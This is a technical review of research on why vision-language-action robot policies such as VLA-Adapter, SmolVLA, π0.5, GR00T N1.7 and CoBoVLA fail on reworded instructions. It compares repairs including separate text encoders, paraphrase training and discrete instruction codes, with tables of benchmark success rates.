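These two experiments support Yin and Zhang's conclusion better than the replacement they emphasise, because neither gives the model any information about the correct task. A dummy image is the same for every instruction, and removing directions that came from other tasks can only take information away. Since the robot then succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes, the paraphrase's own features must usually have contained enough information to identify the task.

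For VLA-Adapter, the meaning probably survives in many of the episodes that fail, but the evidence doesn't extend to all of them. With the dummy image, the robot still failed on 38% of LIBERO-Para, and losing the meaning of an unfamiliar noun could explain many of those failures. Yin and Zhang report no comparable test for SmolVLA or π0.5.

Kim and colleagues had concluded from the robot's paths that most of VLA-Adapter's failures came from misidentifying the task. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a path doesn't show whether the VLM failed to retain the task or the action module misread the VLM's features. Checking whether Qwen's features in each failed episode were still closest to those of the correct instruction would help separate these cases.

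Fine-tuning may also cause a loss of meaning, because it can change a VLM's language features a great deal. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compares a VLM's text features before and after standard robot training. The similarity fell to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the two sets have the same structure. This change isn't necessarily a loss of meaning, and Wulff and Cangelosi point out that a change in a model's features need not affect its behaviour.

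SmolVLA had by far the lowest success rate on paraphrases, even though its language model stayed frozen during robot training, so damage from fine-tuning also can't explain its result.

### The repair

Yin and Zhang's remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-Binding (GSR), gives the policy a second encoding of the instruction. A frozen text encoder, T5-large, processes the instruction without any images, so its features stay the same throughout an episode. The policy then combines these features with the camera images.

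In VLA-Adapter, Qwen still receives the images, but its text input is always "perform the task", so the action module has to get the actual instruction from T5. Yin and Zhang train this module from scratch on the ten original LIBERO-Goal instructions, without paraphrases. The standard VLA-Adapter also starts with an untrained action module, so retraining alone can't account for an improvement.

SmolVLA needs a different connection because it mixes words, images and the robot's state early. GSR inserts T5's features at the positions where SmolVLA's VLM normally holds the instruction, and the VLM then processes them together with the image. π0.5 uses a similar connection but also keeps the instruction itself in its VLM, because the VLM already handles paraphrases fairly well.

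| Model | Version | Original | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Standard | 98.2% | 46.82% |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added, instruction kept | 97.0% | 47.31% |
| VLA-Adapter | GSR | 98.0% | 70.94% |
| SmolVLA | Standard | 72.0% | 4.47% |
| SmolVLA | T5 added, instruction kept | 76.0% | 13.49% |
| SmolVLA | GSR | 78.0% | 49.12% |
| π0.5 | Standard | 93.0% | 73.60% |
| π0.5 | GSR | 91.0% | 75.59% |
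| π0.5 | GSR, trained twice as long | 96.0% | 75.76% |

VLA-Adapter gained 24 points and SmolVLA gained 45 without any new sentences in training. An action module trained on only ten sentences can evidently handle many others if it receives suitable language features. But the repaired VLA-Adapter still loses 27 points on paraphrases, about as much as the standard π0.5 lost when Kim and colleagues tested it.

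π0.5 gained only 2 points. Yin and Zhang trained each version once, so a difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs. They emphasise that π0.5 with GSR has a smaller drop than the standard version (15.4 points against 19.4), but half of that improvement comes from its lower success rate on the original instructions. After longer training restored that rate, the drop was 20.2 points. It did reach a PRIDE score of 70.4, just above Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 69.2, though CoBoVLA has since scored higher.

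The repair doesn't show whether Qwen preserved the meaning. T5 would help if Qwen's features held the task in an unstable form, or if they had lost the task and T5's features had kept it.

### Why adding the encoder alone failed

VLA-Adapter barely improved when it received T5's features and kept the original sentence in Qwen. To see which source the robot followed, Yin and Zhang gave the VLM and T5 conflicting instructions. These are success rates on the correct task:

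| Policy | Both correct | Wrong instruction to VLM | Wrong instruction to T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, T5 added | 47.31% | 5.11% | 44.0% |
| SmolVLA, T5 added | 13.49% | 2.25% | 3.23% |
| π0.5, GSR | 75.59% | 2.88% | 74.0% |

VLA-Adapter followed Qwen and almost ignored T5. This is unsurprising, because Qwen's features already identify the task perfectly on the ten training sentences, so the action module could meet the training objective without learning from T5. Replacing Qwen's sentence with a neutral one means the module can no longer identify the task from that sentence.

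The last row casts doubt on T5's role in the repaired π0.5. Giving T5 the wrong instruction lowered success by only 1.6 points, so the policy hardly used T5's output.

SmolVLA did badly whenever either source was wrong. Yin and Zhang say its first version failed because T5's features went straight to the action module without interacting with the image. But the successful version also removed the real instruction from the VLM, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

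Yin and Zhang ran two further controls on VLA-Adapter to check that the gain came from T5. In one, they added trainable parameters without a text encoder. In the other, they replaced T5 with a Qwen vision-language model. They report 46.82% for both, exactly the standard model's score. Three different policies are very unlikely to each succeed in exactly 1,916 of 4,092 episodes. Either the additions had no effect on the robot's actions or the paper repeats the baseline figure, so the paper needs to explain these results more clearly.

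### A small test on a physical robot

Yin and Zhang also tried VLA-Adapter on a two-armed robot with four objects on the table. Six tasks shared the same starting scene, so only the instruction specified which object to pick up or stack. The robot made five attempts at each task with the original wording and five with a paraphrase.

The standard policy made the same movement whatever the task and failed every time, even with the original instructions, so its results can't show any effect of paraphrasing. With GSR, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the original wording and 12 of 30 with paraphrases. The entire drop came from one task, where "pick up the leftmost cube" became "grasp the cube that is leftmost".

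GSR clearly helped this robot use the instruction. The test provides much less evidence about paraphrases, because the new wordings barely differ from the originals and the repaired policy never succeeded on three of the six tasks.

### ParaVLA

ParaVLA separates words and images further by using no VLM. T5 encodes the instruction once, at the start of the task, and the image encoder DINOv2 processes the camera images. The two sets of features are combined only in the action module, which attends to each in a separate step. The model uses 0.33 billion parameters at each control step, about a tenth as many as π0.5. It is trained without paraphrases.

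Yin and Zhang describe ParaVLA's robustness to rewording as "near-perfect" because it succeeded 92.0% of the time with the original instructions and 91.0% with paraphrases. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, and the paraphrased test used the same ten mild, hand-written paraphrases. On the full LIBERO-Para benchmark, ParaVLA scored 72.51%. Arora and colleagues later compared the 92.0% with this benchmark result, rounded to 72.5%, and listed a drop of 19.5 points, rather than the 1-point drop in Yin and Zhang's test.

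That drop is approximate, because the 92.0% comes from only 100 episodes. Arora and colleagues also note that test conditions affect such baselines. SmolVLA scored 92% in Yin and Zhang's set-up and 83% in theirs, from the same starting positions.

ParaVLA's success rate of 72.51% is still impressive for such a small model, close to π0.5's 73.60% and far above VLA-Adapter's 46.82%. A bigger ParaVLA may not do much better, however. Yin and Zhang tried a larger version of DINOv2 and didn't see the improvement that VLMs typically show with size.

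In another ParaVLA experiment, Yin and Zhang replaced T5 with the language part of SmolVLA's VLM and kept the rest of the design. Success was 85.0% with the original instructions but fell to 41.0% with paraphrases. They conclude that standard VLMs "pollute" language features. But if the replacement encoder also processed the sentence without an image, as the design implies, mixing words with pictures can't have caused this drop. The choice of text encoder seems to matter a great deal even when language and vision are processed separately.

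## GR00T N1.7: the right object chosen, the task not completed

Yin and Zhang replaced the features of a whole instruction in VLA-Adapter, so their experiment can't show what a single unfamiliar word does. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, changed one noun at a time in instructions to GR00T N1.7, an open VLA from Nvidia. They recorded separately which object the robot went for and whether it finished the task.

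### Two bowls in one scene

Kurihara and Sunamoto used the version of GR00T N1.7 that Nvidia had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial. Most tasks in that suite can be identified from the picture alone, but two share a scene with one black bowl on the stove and another on a wooden cabinet. One instruction is "pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate". The other names the wooden cabinet instead of the stove. When they removed the phrase giving the bowl's location, success fell to 0% on the stove task and 4% on the cabinet task.

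They then replaced the landmark's name with synonyms not found in the fine-tuning instructions, or with made-up words. They ran 50 episodes with each wording and counted a bowl as approached if the gripper came within 10 cm of it.

| Task | Landmark word | Approached the task's bowl | Approached the other bowl | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | Original | 50 of 50 | 0 | 49 |
| Stove | Five synonyms | 237 of 250 | 3 | 225 |
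| Stove | Three made-up words | 0 of 150 | 9 | 0 |
| Cabinet | Original | 50 of 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Cabinet | Five synonyms | 223 of 250 | 0 | 169 |
| Cabinet | Three made-up words | 4 of 150 | 0 | 2 |

The made-up words show that filling the gap with any noun isn't enough. Synonyms for the wrong landmark also redirected the arm. The robot approached the bowl on the stove in all 50 episodes when the cabinet instruction contained "hob", and the bowl on the cabinet in 41 of 50 when the stove instruction contained "sideboard". GR00T N1.7 was therefore using the meanings of these words.

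The 10 cm threshold matters on the cabinet task. With made-up words, the gripper came within 15 cm of the bowl on the cabinet about half the time, whichever task it was doing, so the arm tends to drift toward that bowl when it has no usable landmark. The stove task gives clearer evidence, because the arm moved in the opposite direction when the instruction used synonyms.

### Reaching the bowl without finishing

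On the cabinet task, the robot completed 67.6% of episodes with synonyms and 100% with the original word. In 54 of the 81 failures it approached the right bowl, and in the other 27 it approached neither bowl. It never approached the wrong one. Kim and colleagues had classified most failures on LIBERO-Para as planning failures because the gripper's path was far from the usual one. A robot that chooses the right bowl and then follows an unusual path could also be classified that way.

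Kurihara and Sunamoto didn't score grasping separately, so a missed grasp and a dropped bowl look the same in their results. The movement did change before the robot had the bowl, however. With the original word the gripper always came within 6 cm of the bowl's reference point, but with synonyms it did so in only 156 of 250 episodes. (Getting that close wasn't essential, since 169 episodes succeeded.)

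GR00T N1.7 succeeded much less often with some synonyms than with others. In one run, it succeeded in 45 of 50 episodes with "cupboard", 39 with "dresser", 35 with "bureau", 28 with "sideboard" and 25 with "chest of drawers". On the stove task, it succeeded every time with "hob", and only "hotplate" led to clearly fewer successes, with 31.

"Hotplate" doesn't fit the paper's title very well. In a later run, it succeeded in 32 of 50 episodes. The robot approached the right bowl in 37 episodes, the wrong one in 4 and neither in 9, so in most of the 18 failures it never approached the right bowl.

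Kurihara and Sunamoto checked whether the words were too obscure by asking Cosmos-Reason2-2B, the VLM from which Nvidia built GR00T's language part, which bowl each instruction meant. It favoured the right bowl in 199 of 200 cases, though only 150 of the 200 tested a synonym. But GR00T keeps only the first 16 of that model's 28 layers, and Nvidia trained those further, so the VLM inside GR00T may be worse at interpreting the instructions.

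### Before and after the connector

GR00T N1.7's action module has two parts. A connector receives the VLM's output and lets the vectors for all the words and image patches influence one another. A generator then produces the movement from the resulting vectors.

The effect of one word can be isolated because the VLM processes the images first and then the sentence from left to right. A word can therefore affect only its own vectors and those after it. Before the connector, the image vectors are identical whether the instruction mentions the stove or the cabinet, but after it any vector can carry information about the landmark.

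In episodes with the original instruction, Kurihara and Sunamoto used activation patching, which they call pasting, to replace some vectors with those from the other instruction. The table shows how many of 50 episodes then went to the other bowl, with the stove task first:

| Vectors replaced | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark word | 50, 50 | 0, 1 |
| Rest of the instruction | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
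| Image | identical | 6, 1 |
| Landmark and rest of the instruction | not tested | 41, 47 |
| Landmark and image | not tested | 50, 50 |
| Everything except the landmark | 0, 0 | 49, 42 |

Before the connector, one or two vectors determine which bowl the robot takes. After it, changing the landmark's own vectors has almost no effect, but changing any two of the three groups usually redirects the robot. The connector evidently spreads the information about which bowl to take across the sentence and the image.

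Pasting in the original word's vectors can also restore success. For the five weakest synonyms, pasting before the connector raised completed episodes from 158 to 244 of 250, while pasting after it raised them only to 217. Kurihara and Sunamoto had picked these words for their low scores, which could have exaggerated the gain, but repeat runs gave similar baselines of 149 and 154.

As with VLA-Adapter, this experiment doesn't show where the failure begins, because the pasted vectors supply the right answer. Kurihara and Sunamoto say only that it shows where one can change a word's effect.

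They also hid the landmark's vectors from the generator after the connector. This made no clear difference with the original words, but with the five weak synonyms, the number of completed episodes fell from 154 to 98. When a word is unfamiliar, the information that has spread to other vectors may be too weak to replace the word's own vectors.

Hiding information at this late stage can be misleading. When they hid every instruction word after the connector, the robot still completed the stove task in 45 of 50 episodes, as if it didn't need the words. Yet it had failed every time when the instruction left out the landmark. By the time they hid the words, the connector had already passed the information on to the image vectors. (On the cabinet task, the same change cut success to 21 of 50.)

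### A repair with one extra word

Kurihara and Sunamoto next fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on the same demonstrations with more varied landmark words. The stove instruction sometimes said "hotplate", the cabinet instruction sometimes said "chest of drawers", and a third task had three alternatives for "ramekin". Two control policies had the original instructions or varied verbs. The VLM stayed frozen throughout. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the four cabinet synonyms that were still absent from training:

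| Fine-tuning | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 63.0% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Varied verbs | 69.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| Varied landmarks | 99.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Varied landmarks, training only the connector | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

One extra name for the cabinet was enough to fix the failures with four other names. The control with varied verbs shows that variety alone wasn't responsible for the improvement.

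Copying the connector's parameters from the repaired policy into the policy trained on original instructions also raised success to about 98%. Copying the rest of the action module instead raised it to between 87.5% and 91.0%. Copying the connector is therefore enough for the repair, but training also made useful changes to the rest of the module.

As a side effect of the repair, the fully fine-tuned policy approached the bowl on the cabinet in roughly half the episodes when the instruction contained a made-up word, even on the stove task. Since that bowl is the correct one on the cabinet task, part of the gain might come from a new default of approaching it. This can't be the main cause, because the policy completed the cabinet task in only 10 to 15 of 50 episodes with a made-up word. A better test would use synonyms that name the other bowl, but the policy already succeeded at least 96%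 of the time on the stove task's remaining synonyms without the repair, leaving little room for improvement.

### The ramekin problem

Another task asks for the bowl next to the ramekin, a small baking dish. Synonyms lowered the success rate much more than made-up words with no meaning did. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in only 32 of 250 episodes (12.8%) with five synonyms, but in 107 of 151 (70.9%) with three made-up words.

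The robot still approached the right bowl in 225 of the 250 synonym episodes. It did the same in 149 of 151 episodes with made-up words, so this is weak evidence that it understood the synonyms. Perhaps the synonyms drew the arm partly towards the ramekin itself, but Kurihara and Sunamoto didn't test this.

Pasting the vector for "ramekin" before the connector raised success from 29 of 254 episodes to 251 of 251. The same intervention therefore repairs two failures that look quite different, which is another reason not to infer the cause of a failure from a successful paste.

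The main findings cover one version of one model on two tasks in simulation, and four of the five weak synonyms are names for furniture. The few results for other versions of GR00T N1.7 are mixed. The version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal completed 248 of 250 episodes with synonyms for the destination. The version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Object completed 432 of 450 episodes when an object's new name shared at least one token with the trained name, but only 1 of 50 when it shared none.

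### Choosing without finishing in π0

An earlier paper, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also scored choice and completion separately. It tested several policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded whether the gripper moved close to the right object, whether it grasped the object and whether the robot finished the task. When an instruction used a clue such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, a fine-tuned π0 moved the gripper close to the right object in 89.5% of episodes but finished the task in only 26.4%.

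That resembles GR00T's result on the cabinet task but is weaker evidence. On the unmodified tasks, π0 headed for the right object in 99.0% of episodes but finished the task in only 47.6%, which means much of the gap did not come from the wording. Many scenes also contained only the object to move and its destination, so a policy could choose correctly without understanding the clue. When Fang and colleagues added distracting objects, π0 headed for the right object only 38.9% of the time. Kurihara and Sunamoto avoided this problem by using two bowls and testing made-up words.

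Retraining worked less well for Fang and colleagues. After they fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions, it headed for the right object 98.6% of the time with both the original verb and an unfamiliar one, but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. Retraining may have worked better for GR00T on the cabinet task because the robot could already do that task perfectly with the original word, and because the training varied the same word that the test changed.

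### Following one word and ignoring another

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that GR00T N1.7 uses a word's meaning. When the instruction named a different visible object in LIBERO-Object scenes, GR00T went for the original object in 96.5% of trials and the named one in 1.3%. On a physical robot, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

The difference probably comes from what the policy needed to learn. The stove and cabinet tasks share a scene, so the policy had to use the landmark word to choose between them in training, whereas each LIBERO-Object scene had only one trained target. Kurihara and Sunamoto found the same contrast within a single policy. It followed the landmark word, but when they named a destination other than the plate, it still put the bowl on the plate in 196 of 200 episodes. The plate is the destination in every LIBERO-Spatial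 instruction.

They then fine-tuned this policy on LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, some of which paired different destination phrases with different actions. The robot put the bowl at the named place in 72% to 76% of episodes when a quarter of the demonstrations for three bowl tasks had this pairing, and in 90% to 95% when all of them had it.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the named object from the model's internal features. It was almost perfectly accurate, which they take as evidence that the model encodes the target but doesn't act on it. But the classifier's input was an average of the features over the instruction's own tokens, including the object's name, so it only had to detect which noun was in the instruction. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show that GR00T linked the noun to anything in the picture.

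Two disagreements are harder to explain. Replacing object names with random nouns lowered their GR00T's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial only from 97.7% to 96.6%. Their list of nouns to replace omits "stove" but includes "cabinet". If losing "cabinet" did as much damage as Kurihara and Sunamoto found, that one task would have lowered the suite's average by about ten points.

On LIBERO-Object, when the instruction named a different object, Jiang and colleagues' policy still completed the original task in 90.9% of trials, while Kurihara and Sunamoto's policy did so in 1 of 500 trials.

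Jiang and colleagues describe their policy as fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, while Kurihara and Sunamoto used versions fine-tuned on one suite at a time. The tests also used different starting positions. Either difference might be responsible, and running both policies from the same starting positions would help show whether the positions matter.

### Does an instruction retrieve a stored movement?

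Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, offer a more general explanation. They suggest that a fine-tuned policy behaves roughly as if it finds the training instruction $\ell_j$ most similar to the new instruction $\ell$ and carries out the movement learned for it:

$$k(\ell) = \arg\min_j \, d\big(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a vector and $d$ measures distance. The camera still guides the arm, but only within the chosen movement.

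One study changed instructions or scenes in 381 simulated episodes and labelled what the robot did. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour, or a mixture of familiar ones, in 73% of episodes, and π0.5 did so in 69%. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 often carried out another task it had been trained on, so it wasn't simply ignoring the words.

Kurihara and Sunamoto's result doesn't fit the simplest form of this idea. If the robot retrieved the movement for "wooden cabinet" when it was given "sideboard", it should finish the task as reliably as it does with the original word. Instead it often approached the right bowl but failed to complete the task. An unfamiliar word may produce an imprecise version of the stored movement. Chen and colleagues could allow for this because they present the formula as an idealisation.

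Another experiment replaced all the features that GR00T's action module receives with features from a different task. The arm ended nearer that task's object in 121 of 200 episodes but never completed the task. The replacement features came from the task's opening frame and never changed, so the robot was working from an out-of-date picture. That alone could explain the failures, so the result isn't clear evidence of another split between choosing an object and completing the task.

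Their paper also reports that LIBERO-PRO's released code gave policies the original instruction even when the test was supposed to use a paraphrase or a new task, which helps explain the 0% scores on changed tasks. With the error fixed, π0.5 completed between 11.0% and 53.0% of the changed tasks, depending on the suite. Its success rate on LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases of LIBERO-Goal instructions was still 94.6%, compared with 71.4% on LIBERO-Para, so LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases must be much milder.

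GR00T N1.7 scored 88.8% on the corrected LIBERO-Spatial paraphrases and 93.6% on the originals. An average like this can hide a serious weakness, since a 32-point drop on the cabinet task alone would lower it by only 3 points. The weakness is much easier to see on LIBERO-Para, where *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lists a success rate of 74.3% for the model.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues vary the scene instead of the words, so that the same instruction requires different movements. They tried this on a physical robot arm with 400 demonstrations. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with paraphrases but only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions, so the paraphrase test alone would have made it look robust. A policy trained on four layouts, with demonstrations of the same instruction paired during training, succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with paraphrases and 35 of 40 with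 objects in new positions.

### Synonyms and random nouns without movement

Wulff and Cangelosi studied the action modules of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 by swapping features between runs with original and altered instructions. They measured how much each swap changed the predicted movement's error relative to a recorded demonstration. Synonyms had some of the weakest effects, and reversed directions, such as "right" for "left", had the strongest. GR00T was more sensitive to nouns than to verbs, which agrees with Kurihara and Sunamoto's finding that rewriting the verb or word order left success at 98% to 99% on the tasks that depend on the landmark.

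π0.5 seemed more sensitive to verbs, but that result is less secure. It relies on a fast approximation to swapping features. The approximation matched exact swaps closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) and hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

Wulff and Cangelosi found that replacing a noun with the name of a random object had almost the same effect on GR00T as replacing it with a synonym. Kurihara and Sunamoto, by contrast, found a large difference between the effects of synonyms and made-up words. But Wulff and Cangelosi used the LIBERO-Long tasks, where the picture mostly identifies the task, so the exact noun may matter little.

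Wulff and Cangelosi also executed no actions, so they couldn't measure which object the robot would choose or whether it would finish the task. They suggest closed-loop tests as a next step. Kurihara and Sunamoto found that such tests can reveal large effects that an open-loop score misses. Copying everything except the connector from the repaired policy changed their open-loop score on the cabinet task by no more than 0.012, on a scale where 1 means that a synonym gives the same movement as the original word. The same change raised closed-loop success by 23 to 30 points.

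## CoBoVLA and varied training language: repairs made in training

Fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 with one extra name for the cabinet fixed most of its failures with four other names. ParaVLA, the small model by Yin and Zhang, keeps words and images separate until the action module, which let it score 72.5% on LIBERO-Para without training on any paraphrases. These results suggest that developers can train a policy on more varied language or limit what the rest of the system receives from the sentence.

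### The language in robot datasets

Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues measured how varied the instructions in robot datasets are (*Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, 2025). They later extended the analysis to LIBERO and to text used to train chatbots (*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, 2026).

They counted distinct sentences and words. To estimate the variety of meanings, they turned sentences into vectors and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation. For syntax, they compared the grammatical trees of sentence pairs, where higher similarity means less variety.

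| Dataset | Distinct sentences | Distinct words | Directions | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 33 | 5.1% |
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 | 34 | 12.2% |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 42 | 8.9% |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 | 86 | 9.2% |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1,189 | 125 | 3.7% |
| ALFRED (household instructions) | 126,005 | 2,627 | 159 | 5.7% |
| Alpaca (chatbot instructions) | 52,996 | 18,141 | 231 | 3.7% |

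The first five datasets are common in VLA research and have small vocabularies. RT-1's 49 words include "pick" and "move" but not "grab" or "lift". The syntactic results are more mixed, since BRIDGE is as varied as Alpaca on this measure.

Wanna and colleagues also report that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the VLA datasets are unique. That figure depends heavily on how often each task was recorded. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, all with the same sentence, so its share couldn't exceed 2% however much the sentences varied between tasks.

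The 2025 paper tests OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) using paraphrases by GPT-4o that avoid the suite's usual verbs, object names and sentence patterns. Success fell by about half, from 66.0% to 31.7%. The difference across the ten tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0002$).

The abstract attributes this drop to "minor syntactic shifts", but the paraphrases also replaced "mug" with "cup" and "turn on" with "activate". The test therefore shows that OpenVLA is sensitive to rewording, but it doesn't separate the effects of syntax and vocabulary. It also can't show that narrow training language caused the drop, because that requires training the same policy with and without varied wording.

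### Training on paraphrases

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran this comparison. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases, about 21 per task. A control policy had the same demonstrations and the same amount of training, but with the original instructions. Each success rate below comes from 250 episodes:

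| OpenVLA version | Original instructions | Paraphrases in the training set | New paraphrases | Instruction for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Trained on originals | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | – |

The policy trained as a control barely improved, so the improvement came from the varied wording. The last column shows how often the policy completed the original task when the instruction asked for a different one. That rate stayed near zero after training on paraphrases, so the policy hadn't become robust by ignoring the instruction.

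The method also worked on LIBERO-Goal, where the drop under paraphrase shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0 for OpenVLA and from 10.4 to zero for OpenVLA-OFT. However, Li and colleagues had told the LLM to keep every reference to an object, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of replacing "stove" with "hob".

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) trained a small VLA on 20 paraphrases for each of 40 LIBERO instructions. Training without the paraphrases lowered success on the language part of LIBERO-Plus by 12.3 points but didn't affect the other six parts. *In-Context VLA* (2026) varied the number of sentence templates used to give the policy extra information about a scene. Success with the original instructions levelled off after very few templates, but success with new paraphrases kept rising up to about 24.

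Adding training sentences helps only if they still identify the task. In *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA*, Shin (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on 100 recordings paired at random with five generic phrases, such as "To manipulate the objects in front of it, the robot must". The share of predicted action values that exactly matched the recordings fell from 6.6% to 5.1%, while the share of near matches rose from 40.8% to 42.5%. The robot never acted on the predictions, so this is very weak evidence of robustness to rewording.

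### Paraphrases written from the image

An LLM that receives only a sentence doesn't know what else is in the scene. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, therefore gave a VLM the image too. Their method, TREAD, has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the instruction and the first image to divide the task into sub-tasks.
2. It finds the start and end of each sub-task in the video.
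3. It rewords each sub-task using the objects' appearance and position. "Pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop".

Kuramshin and colleagues applied TREAD to 570 LIBERO demonstrations and fine-tuned two policies, π0-FAST and the older Octo. They then tested reworded instructions, such as "close the drawer" for "close the bottom drawer of the cabinet". These are success rates on tasks with a single goal, with standard errors:

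| Training data | π0-FAST | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 47 ± 20% | 82 ± 2% |
| Sub-tasks added | 77 ± 7% | 76 ± 17% |
| Sub-tasks added, with varied wording | 67 ± 14% | 91 ± 6% |

The full method raised success by 20 points for π0-FAST and 9 for Octo, though the paper's text assigns these gains to the wrong models. π0-FAST did better without the varied wording, so the paraphrases can't explain its gain. Octo's results are consistent with a benefit from paraphrases, but the standard errors are too large to be confident of one. On reworded tasks with two goals, the full method changed the rate of completing both by at most 3 points.

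### CAST: other tasks in the same scene

Paraphrasing adds new wordings of the instruction for the same movement. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds instructions for different movements in the same scene, so that the policy needs the words to determine which movement is correct.

The information-theoretic limit that Lian and colleagues used helps explain the difference. Let $m$ be the task that an instruction $\ell$ describes. If the demonstrated movement $a$ depends on the wording only through the task, then for a given image $v$,

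$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(m \mid v)$$

A thousand ways of saying "open the cabinet" leave the right-hand side unchanged, while a second task in the same scene raises it.

For example, one recording shows a robot putting corn in a pot while a plate is also in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes "put the corn on the plate". Nobody recorded that movement, so a second model turns the proposal into a short step ("move the corn to the plate") and an existing policy generates the movement. Glossop and colleagues produced 500,000 such instructions from 60,000 recordings. The labels contain many errors. In a check on similar data for navigation robots, human judges found about 70% of the labels there correct.

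On a physical robot arm, the policy trained with these labels succeeded in 32 of 60 trials across six tasks with distracting objects in view, compared with 19 of 60 for the policy trained without them. The paper prints the first total as 35, but its rows add up to 32. The difference between the policies is about 2.5 standard errors. The policy without the labels put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials but never in the pot or on the cloth, as one would expect if it favoured the plate whatever the instruction.

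Glossop and colleagues' method teaches a policy that "pot" and "plate" call for different movements, but not that "stove" and "hob" call for the same one. A robot may need both kinds of training, but the researchers didn't test paraphrases.

### How CoBoVLA turns words into codes

CoBoVLA, the policy by Arora and colleagues, takes the second approach. It consists of three networks, and only the first receives the sentence. Here is how it handles "put the bowl on top of the cabinet":

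1. A text encoder converts the instruction into six step codes, each chosen from a list of 32. The result is 16 16 16 27 16 16.
2. A planner combines these codes with the camera images and the robot's state. It predicts the next three segments of movement, each written as two action codes, one coarse and one fine. For example, coarse code 25 moves the open gripper forward, 7 lowers it and 0 lifts an object.
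3. The action module receives the action codes, the images and the robot's state, and computes the movements. It never receives the sentence or the step codes.
4. After five control steps, the planner and action module run again with new images and the same step codes.

Arora and colleagues learned the step codes from pairs of paraphrases. The codes for one sentence have to predict the codes for the other, which encourages paraphrases to share codes. A decoder also has to reconstruct the second sentence from the first one's codes, which prevents the encoder from giving every instruction the same code. Claude wrote the 27,222 paraphrases, which cover the 40 LIBERO instructions and 191 new combinations of their actions, objects and places.

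The action codes came from the demonstrations. A program cut each demonstration into the segments that described it in the fewest bits. More cuts require more codes but make the movements easier to reconstruct.

The paraphrase "situate the container on top of the storage unit" gets the same step codes as the original instruction. After that, the wording can't affect what the robot does, and the robot completes the task.

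"Put the bowl on top of the sideboard" looks closer to the original, but the encoder gives it the codes for "put the bowl on the plate" (13 13 13 27 13 13), so the robot puts the bowl on the plate. The encoder made this mistake with 32 of the 34 paraphrases of this task that used "sideboard".

When given the same synonym, GR00T N1.7 often approached the correct bowl but failed to complete the task. CoBoVLA is more likely to carry out the wrong task competently. Its developers can read the codes before the robot moves, but they would notice a valid code for the wrong task only by comparing it with the instruction.

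### Results and ablations

CoBoVLA, which has only 0.25 billion parameters, succeeded in 91.4% of 500 LIBERO-Goal episodes with the original instructions and 81.1% of 4,092 LIBERO-Para episodes with reworded ones. This 10.3-point drop was the smallest in Arora and colleagues' comparison, but the failure rate still more than doubled, from 8.6% to 18.9%.

The codes show where the failures come from:

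| Step codes for the paraphrase | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the original instruction | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Same as for one of the other nine tasks | 181 | 0.0% |
| Different from those of all ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |
| Correct codes plus an unnecessary second step | 35 | 100.0% |

The 91.0% success rate almost has to match the rate on original instructions, because the planner receives the same codes in both cases. The encoder produced the right codes for 84.5% of the paraphrases, which is more informative because nearly the whole drop in success comes from the other 15.5%.

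CoBoVLA still has difficulty with new object names. It succeeded 78.2% of the time when only the object's name was replaced with a loose substitute, and 89.1% when only the action wording changed.

Arora and colleagues also tested how much of the result comes from the paraphrase data and how much from the discrete codes. The original instructions were tested in 100 episodes and the paraphrases in 200:

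| Policy | Original instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 83% | 8% |
| SmolVLA fine-tuned on the same paraphrases | 67% | 36.5% |
| CoBoVLA's design, discrete step codes | 93% | 77% |
| CoBoVLA's design, continuous vectors | 82% | 65.5% |

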